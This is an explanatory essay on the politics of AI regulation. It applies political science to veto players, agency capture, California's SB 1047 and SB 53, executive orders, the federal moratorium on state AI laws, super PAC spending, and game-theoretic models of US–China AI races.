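Presidents can speed up partisan division over an issue without meaning to. Frances Lee, a political scientist, studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties divided more on issues the president had taken up, even when those issues had little to do with ideology. Helping the president succeed hurts the other party, whatever the policy is. An AI safety group that wins a president's vocal support may therefore lose votes in the Senate.

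Politicisation moves the players further apart on the scale above and makes each party more united, and both changes shrink the range of policies that can pass. A party that controls everything can still pass a large change, but the other party then has a reason to repeal it. The parties had not divided neatly on AI by July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, but one vote on one provision is weak evidence about the future.

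### What agencies do with the law

No legislature can write the right test for every future AI model. Legislators also use vague words to hide their disagreements, and some are happy to let an agency take the blame for unpopular choices. So a law might tell an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" and let officials decide what that means. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so a company that challenges an agency's interpretation now has a better chance in court.

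Legislators rarely watch an agency closely. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress prefers "fire alarms" to "police patrols". It gives outsiders the information and legal rights they need to complain about an agency, and reacts when they do, rather than inspecting the agency's work itself. This works fairly well when a factory pollutes a river and people downstream can see it, but it would work badly for AI safety tests if only the company and the agency saw the results. An AI law that relies on fire alarms needs to require that results be published or protect employees who report problems, and ideally do both.

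Capture happens when an agency serves the industry it regulates rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. A rule that costs each voter a dollar and earns a few firms millions will have organised supporters and hardly any organised opponents. Capture can also happen unintentionally. Officials who need to understand a new model may have to ask the company that built it, and many may hope to work there later.

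Large developers could capture an AI testing rule by pressing for tests so expensive that small developers can't afford them, or so easy that every model passes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on preventing capture, warn that scholars allege it too readily. To demonstrate capture, a researcher must show what the public interest was, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry worked to cause that shift. A lenient decision or an official's past job at an AI company isn't enough evidence. Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is often partial, so a somewhat captured agency can still be better than none.

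The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. This dual role became hard to defend as the public grew more worried about reactors, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body. A government would repeat this arrangement if it asked one department both to promote its AI industry and to regulate it.

### The Oakland jobs programme

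Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful when an idea beats its competitors and becomes formal policy. In Oakland, California, adopting a policy proved easier than carrying it out. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a young federal agency, promised the city about $23 million in public works, mostly for an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. It hoped the projects would create around 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed people from minority groups. The money was available, and federal officials, the city and employers all said they supported the plan. But three years later, most of the money was unspent and the plan had created very few jobs.

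Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) traced what had gone wrong. They found little open opposition and no villain. Participants agreed with the aim, but many had other commitments, thought something else was more urgent, or worked under rules that didn't fit the agency's. The design made this worse, because the agency paid for buildings first and relied on employers to hire the right people afterwards. Pressman and Wildavsky thought it would have been simpler to subsidize the wages of people employers had already hired. *The EDA in Oakland*, a 2011 retrospective by Laurence O'Toole, singles out their phrase for the main difficulty, "the complexity of joint action".

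They counted 30 decision points, which required 70 separate agreements. If each agreement independently has a chance p of going through, the chance that all n go through is pⁿ. With a 95% chance each, the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%. With 99% each, it is about half. At 95%, the chance of overall success falls below 50% after 14 agreements. Delays also add up, since 70 agreements that take three weeks each, one after another, take four years.

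This makes it hard to explain why plenty of government programmes work. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that agreements aren't independent and that people don't give up after one refusal. They ask again, bundle several approvals into one deal, use early agreements to win later ones, or scale back the programme. Some illustrative numbers show how much each can matter.

| What happens | Chance that everything goes through |
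|---|---|
| 70 independent approvals at 95%, one attempt each | 3% |
| Officials retry each refusal once, again with a 95% chance | 84% |
| Officials retry each refusal once, with only a 50% chance | 17% |
| Negotiators bundle the 70 into 10 packages at 95% each | 60% |
| After 10 approvals at 95%, a bandwagon raises the other 60 to 99.5% | 44% |
| Drafters cut the number of approvals to 35 | 17% |

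The second and third rows differ because someone who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again. Bundling approvals helps only if the parties trade, so that each accepts something it dislikes in return for something it wants. A package of seven unrelated approvals has a 0.95⁷, or 70%, chance of passing, and the chance that ten such packages all pass is still 3%. If the same few people make all 70 decisions and either support the programme or don't, the chance could be close to 95%.

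Alexander (1989) re-examined the model in *Improbable Implementation* and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. This is a serious problem, because raising the chance of each approval from 95% to 99% changes the result from almost certain failure to an even chance, and nobody can measure a port authority's goodwill that precisely. The model can't forecast whether a particular AI law will work, but it can help compare two drafts, because the one with fewer separate approvals and more ways to recover from a refusal will usually do better whatever the true probabilities are.

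### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

After a law has passed, a researcher using Kingdon's framework can nearly always find a policy window to explain it. If a disaster leads to no law, the researcher can say the politics stream wasn't ready, and if a law passes without a disaster, they can say something else opened the window. Many people like the framework because it is easy to apply, but that also makes it hard to refute. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies that a specialist had picked as good uses of the framework, and even among these, few connected it seriously to wider theory.

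Ganghof has the same complaint about research on veto players, where researchers often infer what a player wanted from what it did, and then use that to explain the same action. One researcher found that a powerful British government had made concessions on pension reform, although by the usual count it faced no other veto player. The researcher then treated parts of the government as separate players, and the theory fitted again. But the government may have made the concessions because it realised that its original plan would be expensive or unpopular.

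Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can predict that a political system will produce many small changes and occasional huge ones, but not when the next huge one will come or in which field. For AI policy planners, this suggests that most years will bring little change, and that a run of quiet years is little help in predicting what the next year will bring. The budget data support this limited prediction.

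Much of this work also comes from the United States. Kingdon, Lee, and Pressman and Wildavsky all studied American institutions, and Oakland is a single case that became famous because it failed. But DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 studies from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, covering 66 countries, with more on Europe than on North America. About two-thirds of them concern health, governance or the environment, though, and technology isn't among the six largest subjects. Researchers have mostly not tested whether the findings hold for a technology that changes every few months.

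### A safety-testing bill, before and after

A hypothetical American bill covers AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Before releasing such a model, a company must let an approved outside tester check it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A new office in the Commerce Department approves the testers, writes the tests "in consultation with relevant agencies and stakeholders", and may delay any release that poses "unreasonable risk". Congress funds the office each year.

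| Who can stop it | How | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| House majority | Votes against it, or its leaders never schedule a vote | Cost to companies |
| 41 senators | Refuse to end debate, which normally takes 60 votes | A new regulator, or the effect on state laws |
| President | Vetoes it, unless two-thirds of both chambers override | Fear of falling behind China |
| Spending committees | Give the office little or no money | Other priorities |
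| Courts | Strike down part of it or read its powers narrowly | Vague wording |

Only the House, the Senate and the president are veto players in the strict sense over the bill's passage. The spending committees and the courts can still make the law ineffective later, and industry lobbyists can try to influence anyone who holds a veto, though they have none themselves.

A political scientist would probably start with the phrase "in consultation with relevant agencies and stakeholders". The office may need 20 agreements from security agencies, testers, companies and the White House before the first test. If each has a 95% chance, the office has a 36% chance of getting them all on the first attempt. The redraft names one lead agency and treats 60 days of silence from the others as consent. If this leaves eight agreements, the chance rises to 66%, and the office can still retry any that fail.

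The redraft also sets a consequence if the office misses its deadline. Congress did this in a 1984 law on hazardous waste, which would automatically ban some kinds of dumping if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to write standards in time. Under the redraft, if the tests aren't ready within a year, no company could release a covered model without an outside check against its published safety plan. Developers who might have gained from delay would then want the office to finish. But officials might rush out poor tests to meet the deadline.

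A list of specific dangerous abilities replaces the phrase "unreasonable risk," and the law explicitly grants the power to add to the list and to change the computing threshold. Judges would have less room to narrow the law, but opponents would have more to object to, since a senator who would accept a vague phrase may oppose an item on the list. The office moves out of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. A fee fixed in the law funds the office, so that a hostile spending committee can't quietly cut its budget. The fee should not be regularly renegotiated with the companies that pay it, because that would give them leverage over the office. Publishing test results, except for details that would help an attacker, lets outsiders warn the public about problems.

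Getting the votes requires other changes. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) examines ten pieces of environmental legislation and describes how phasing a law in, or coupling it with other legislation, can spread its costs and benefits. The testing duty could apply to the largest developers first, and the bill could be attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. It should have sponsors from both parties before either party's leaders take a position. Someone also has to finish drafting it before there is demand for it, because *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that people who succeed with a proposal tend to have it ready when the issue gets attention.

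The theories conflict on whether to accept a weak law now. On the earlier scale, a law at 2.5 could pass today. But the House majority wants 3, so once the law is at 2.5 the House will accept nothing above 3.5, even after an accident that would otherwise have allowed a law at 5. That favors waiting, but Baumgartner and colleagues argue that new institutions outlast the attention that created them and can change who has influence over an issue, which favors accepting the weak law. An office with a small staff and few powers might write the stronger bill after the accident, or it might spend the years before then growing too close to the companies it tests.

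## Has AI policy suffered from a lack of political understanding?

American AI bills have run into most of the obstacles that the hypothetical testing bill would face. Some of the people who most want strong rules blame their own side, the AI safety movement, for being bad at politics. The movement consists of the researchers, campaigners and funders most worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Its record from 2023 to 2026 includes a state bill that the governor vetoed, a presidential order that lasted less than fifteen months, a Senate vote won 99 to 1, and about $15 million spent on one congressional candidate who lost.

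### Two California bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, overseen by a new state Board of Frontier Models, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to switch their models off and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

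The bill's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 and the Assembly 41 to 9 (the Assembly count is from Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). The Chamber of Commerce, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, which made it politically easier for a Democratic governor to veto it. In August Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway on 29 September.

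Newsom objected that the bill ignored how and where people use an AI system. He also said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Exactly a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, lists the law's main duties as publishing safety frameworks, reporting serious incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns.

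| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models that cost over $100 million and take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, send it to the attorney general | Publish it and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
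| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Attorney general can sue over harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for each breach of the law's duties |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

Since Newsom's stated objection applies to both bills, it can't be the main reason he treated them differently. SB 53 required much less of companies. It was also politically safer for Newsom to sign, because it was based on advice he had asked for. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, he appointed a group of experts to advise on AI risks, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed that bill. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Anthropic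 endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. Technology trade groups still objected, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following similar European or federal rules.

The defeat of SB 1047 is hard to blame on inexperience. Wiener had been in the state Senate since 2016, won large majorities for the bill and made concessions. But he lacked the consent of one veto player, the governor, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than forty years. The day Newsom vetoed the bill, Economic Security California Action, one of its sponsors, issued *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). A governor can safely ignore overwhelming support from voters who will have forgotten the bill by the next election. Perhaps someone with better contacts in Newsom's office would have settled on a weaker bill in 2024 and saved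 a year. But the loud fight over SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate, in which case the defeat helped SB 53 become law.

### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies training models above the same 10²⁶ threshold to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

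Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks it was careless of safety advocates to push for the order. No executive order is bipartisan, and he says they should first have found Republicans willing to endorse the policy publicly. He also thinks they had little to gain from the order, because a company could have reported an alarming test result and released the model anyway. Congress would still have had to pass a stronger law, and going around it made that harder.

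The advocates had reasons, though. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, neither chamber was close to passing a serious AI law, and many advocates thought they had only a few years. The order also got companies used to the idea of telling the government about dangerous capabilities. And it isn't clear that better tactics would have saved it, because Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's presidential actions that day, on subjects from climate to immigration. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had singled out the AI order for repeal, so it had evidently drawn opposition in its own right.

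By early 2025 the damage to relations with Republicans looked serious. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, wrote that safety policy was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not enough for Democrats to champion it. Green-Lowe, however, found Republican staffers open to the subject and mostly waiting to hear the president's position. Events since then favour Green-Lowe. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and three House Republicans backed a draft law with mandatory safety duties, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Biden's order did turn Republicans against the subject, the effect lasted about a year and a half.

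Green-Lowe's other complaint, that nobody turns researchers' policy proposals into legal text, is better supported. Attention to AI was very high in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and that may have been a policy window. But the senators' framework was still one page long, and Green-Lowe's model bill wasn't ready until the next spring. Even a finished bill might not have passed in 2023, since Congress later passed none of the bills his group worked on.

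### How the moratorium lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Senate rules let such bills pass with a simple majority, so the 47 Democrats needed four of the 53 Republicans to stop it.

Opposition to the ban on state AI laws came mostly from people with little interest in superintelligence. Republican governors and attorneys general didn't want to lose their own powers. Child-safety groups feared the ban would cancel laws protecting minors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect musicians in her state, which had recently outlawed unauthorised AI copies of a singer's voice. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its chief supporter in the Senate, but abandoned the deal a day later. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted to remove the ban.

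The final vote therefore understates how many senators supported the ban. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban was going to lose, and senators had little to gain from being on the losing side of a vote about children and states' rights. The real contest was for the support of a handful of Republicans in the days before the vote.

Safety groups belonged to the winning alliance, and some deserve credit for helping to hold it together. Leicht's mid-2026 essay *The Flood* describes the alliance as "almost impossibly broad", running from Democratic activists to the populist right. Such an alliance can stop a bill because its members only have to agree on what they dislike. The victory is good evidence that the movement had learned to work with people unlike itself, but much weaker evidence that it could get a law passed, which takes the consent of every veto player.

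### Washington against the states

Republicans soon looked for another way to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In November 2025 they circulated new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it didn't pass either. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

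Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, so the administration has had to work indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists its attempts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that its rules could displace laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

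Colorado did back down, at least partly. In 2024 it had passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the suit, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them. It is unclear how much the lawsuit mattered, because the legislature had already delayed the original law after industry complained.

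Trump's December order has the same weakness as Biden's, since a future president can cancel it on their first day in office. AI safety advocates are evidently not the only people who make the mistake of relying on one party and one instrument. Presidents whose staff have decades of experience do it constantly, because issuing an order is faster than getting a law through Congress.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require AI developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three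 years, though they could still regulate how the models are used. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

Several safety groups rejected the trade. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks this was poor judgement, or at least a very large bet. By his account, the groups believe that any deal will improve with time, and they can't easily accept pre-emption because the allies who helped them defeat the moratorium never would. He concedes that the bill was probably never going to pass, but he worries that the next politician who wants to trade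 something for safety rules will expect attack ads from the groups they are trying to please.

So far, waiting has turned out better than he feared. Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Counting Obernolte, six members backed the bill, the same number as had backed the draft, so the advertisements don't seem to have reduced support, though nobody can know how many members never came forward. The bill includes independent audits, which SB 53 lacks. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. That is close to what the objectors wanted. However, Democrats had won the House by then, which probably did more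 to change Trahan's position than any advertisement.

However, no law has passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but they will still need Trump's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. A federal floor also gives Republicans and companies less reason to agree, because if California's rules survive, companies take on a second set of duties without relief from the first.

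### Election money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

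The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, spent over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First, which favors it, spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million from federal records, which is 42% of what the two networks spent in primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may not get a friendlier vote from the result.

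The networks were much less active in the autumn, as public anger over data centres and jobs grew. Days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among these races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost after the opposing candidate coined the nickname "Data Center Darline".

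Super PACs can hide results like these by also backing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this works with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future's approach is modelled on. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. AI groups that want to learn from 2026 should count only the competitive races.

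Political scientists could have told the donors some of this. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and estimated that these have, on average, about zero effect on whom Americans choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion works better in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, so spending early was reasonable. But the research gives no reason to think that $15 million would beat a well-known local rival when the other side was also spending millions.

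Leicht thinks the fight did harm. He argues that when money turns every race it enters into a race about AI, party leaders tell members to avoid the subject and candidates refuse to discuss it. He wants many small funds with different politics instead of one large network, so that opponents have no single target. He would spend some of the money on hiring senior operatives with long-standing reputations in Washington, but he doesn't ask for more scholars.

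### Too little leverage, or too little plain speaking?

The early successes of the safety movement came from reaching politicians first. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates in 2023, and later that year his government set up an AI safety institute and held an international summit at Bletchley Park. Leicht argues that this approach can't work again, because politicians now know something about AI, overestimate how much they know, and can quickly find out which side an expert took on SB 1047.

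He thinks a movement can get politicians to prioritize an issue only if it has voters who care about it, a party that has adopted it, or a policy cheap enough to pass quietly with votes from both sides. He thought AI safety had none of these in 2025. Polls showed support for regulation, but hardly anyone named AI safety among their main concerns. He traces this partly to the movement's founders, who decided to persuade elites rather than the general public. If he is right, the founders knew they could campaign publicly and chose not to.

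Some of his practical advice has aged badly. He warned against "poisoned wins", such as another California fight like SB 1047, because he thought unpopular state laws would damage the movement's reputation and matter little. About seven months later California enacted SB 53, and he described the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which he admired, as largely a federal version of the strongest state laws. Without those laws there would have been much less to trade. His account of public opinion is also partly out of date. In November 2026 voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, though people can dislike a data centre because of their electricity bill and have no view on catastrophic risk.

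Gabriel Alfour, who designed the lobbying campaign of the British group ControlAI, starts from nearly the opposite premise. He argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk that it could cause human extinction. He says policy groups act as if politicians had heard the case and needed delicate persuasion, so they worry about respectability and talk about milder problems. ControlAI sends politicians cold emails and tells them directly about the extinction risk. In a little over a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

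That is a striking result for people whom other experts had told to avoid the subject, and it refutes the claim that politicians won't listen to talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence that laws will follow. The lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and they risk very little by adding their names to a campaign. Britain has no such law yet, and 112 supporters scattered across Parliament can't make a majority government act.

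Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* raises a different objection, that a technical community warned of the danger before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action. The article followed a violent attack that safety groups condemned. Alfour could reply that people won't join a coalition against a danger they haven't heard of, which seems right but incomplete. People worried about children, songs and states' rights defeated the moratorium, and a campaign that talked only about extinction might not have reached them.

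An experiment could settle part of this. Kalla and Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings and tell some of them, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Those offices made senior staff available far more often. Safety groups could randomly vary their message, telling some offices about extinction and others about cyberattacks or child safety, and then count who takes a second meeting, who sponsors a bill and who votes for it. Campaigners prefer to count signatures, perhaps because sponsorship and votes, which matter most, take longest to measure.

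### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it has trouble explaining | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | A veteran legislator led the SB 1047 campaign | Among similar bills in the same legislature, those with experienced staff behind them do better |
| A deliberate strategy that failed | The same strategy worked well in Britain in 2023 | Memos or grant records from the time show people considering public campaigns and rejecting them |
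| Better-funded opponents | The moratorium's defeat, and Bores's defeat despite more money | Lawmakers weaken bills most where companies lobby hardest, whoever wrote the bill |
| A change of government | The veto of SB 1047, by a Democrat, before the change | Federal policies of other Biden-era movements, with more skilled lobbyists, fared as badly |

The change of government probably explains most of what happened to the 2023 order. Trump cancelled 77 other actions with it, and skilled environmental lobbyists also suffered many losses that day. AI policy advocates couldn't control the election, but they could have prepared for a Republican win, which was about as likely as not. Finding Republican endorsers in 2023 would have taken little effort and been worthwhile even if it had only a modest chance of protecting the order.

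Opponents' money is harder to judge as an explanation, because each side describes the other as the rich one. From the New World's *the past and future of ai safety*, a hostile account, says the safety movement had hundreds of millions of dollars behind it and won its early victories because industry and most academics then had little reason to lobby. This fits the timing, since safety advocates did best in 2023, before companies had organised, and lost on SB 1047 once they had. If the account is right, the movement's early success owed less to political skill than its members may have thought, and its later defeats don't show that its skill declined. Lobbying is also less visible than election advertising. The 2026 election results show that AI money is a poor way to choose members of Congress, but they don't show how well it buys delays and amendments once members are in office.

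That leaves inexperience and deliberate strategy, which look alike from outside. A group that never meets Republican staff may not know that it should, or may have decided that its time is better spent elsewhere. An inexperienced group can improve by hiring a former chief of staff, but if a group's leaders or funders have chosen to avoid politics, nobody will act on that person's advice.

State legislatures are the best place to find out. They have passed hundreds of AI laws and considered many more bills, enough to compare bills with similar contents and different backers. A political scientist could record who drafted each bill, whether any of the drafters had worked in that legislature, whether both parties sponsored it, how much companies spent opposing it, and what survived into law. The comparison would be imperfect, since experienced people choose bills that are likely to pass. But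 it would take a couple of research assistants less than a year and cost a very small fraction of what the two sides spent for and against Alex Bores.

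## What does international relations explain about agreements on AI between states?

A federal law could bind every AI developer in the United States but none in China. American senators who fear falling behind China therefore have a reason to oppose safety rules they might otherwise support, and Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. An agreement between the two governments would weaken that argument in both countries. International relations scholars have spent decades studying why states often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both.

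### Why two cautious states may still race

In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Governments often fail to see that their own weapons have this effect. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told a senator in 1949 that any country alarmed by the new NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

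The simplest model of the problem comes from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at their post. If one hunter runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a rabbit too. In the version below, each of two states either races towards more powerful AI or holds back. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

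| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Suppose each state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is the better choice only if 4p is more than 2 + p, so p must be above two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will race, although it would much prefer that neither did.

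Early warning can change this decision even if neither state becomes more trustworthy. Suppose a state would learn within weeks that its rival had started racing, soon enough to catch up part of the way. Its payoff from holding back while the rival races rises from 0 to 1, so holding back is worth 1 + 3p and the threshold falls to one half. The state that was 60% confident now holds back. Jervis makes the same point: a state that can withstand being cheated can wait and see what the other does. He lists several other ways to encourage cooperation, and in this game a one-point change in the payoff that any of them affects lowers the threshold by the same amount.

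| Change | Possible cause | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% |
| Being left behind rises from 0 to 1 | Early warning | 50% |
| Mutual restraint rises from 4 to 5 | The two states share the benefits of AI | 50% |
| Racing alone falls from 3 to 2 | Other countries refuse to trade with the racer | 50% |
| Racing together falls from 2 to 1 | An accident shows leaders the danger | 50% |
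| Racing alone rises from 3 to 5 | Leaders come to believe the winner will dominate the world | No level is enough |

The last change turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. States can still cooperate if they play many rounds, because each can punish cheating in the next one. Jervis therefore recommends breaking a large deal into a series of small ones. But this works only if a state can survive losing a round. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to a single invention. If that is right, there will be many rounds, but if one breakthrough settles everything, the threat of later retaliation will do very little to deter cheating.

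When officials rank the possible outcomes of a rivalry, they can leave out the one in which both sides hold back. Jervis found a British army memo from 1903 that compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building and never mentioned that neither might build. A memo on AI that compares only "we win", "they win" and "both race" makes the same mistake.

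### What the game leaves out

The game has only two players. Suppose four other states or companies could each spoil the deal by racing, and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is just below the threshold. Racing is also a matter of degree, and a country that is behind may value the outcomes differently from the leader. Nobody can measure these values, so the model is useful for seeing which changes would help, but not for predicting what China will do.

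It also leaves out communication between the states. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thinks it far-fetched that two states would get stuck in a stag hunt, because they could simply tell each other their plans. Given the payoffs above, this seems too optimistic. A state that intends to race gets 3 if the other holds back and 2 if it doesn't, so it would promise restraint even while planning to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed this out in 1990.

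Fearon's own work explains why statements often fail to convince in harder cases. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia would say so even if it was bluffing, and the secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon shows in a formal model that announcements a state can make at no loss to itself do not change the risk of war. To be believed, a state has to do something that an insincere state would avoid. For AI, that might mean closing a data centre or letting foreigners inspect one.

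### Promises that a stronger state can't make

War is expensive, so there should nearly always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach it. One is that they have private information and reasons to lie about it, as in 1914. The other is a commitment problem, in which the parties cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 10 a year for ten years. If they fought a war, each would lose 15 and the winner would take everything. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to each, and splitting the prize equally is worth 50. But in a year one state will have much better AI, and would then win 90% of the time. After that, the weaker state could expect to win at most 9 of the remaining 90 by fighting, so the stronger one has no reason to offer it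 more. Even if the weaker state got all 10 in the first year, it would end up with no more than 19, so it does better by attacking now, which is worth 35.

The states in this example understand each other. The rising state would promise an equal split for all ten years, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

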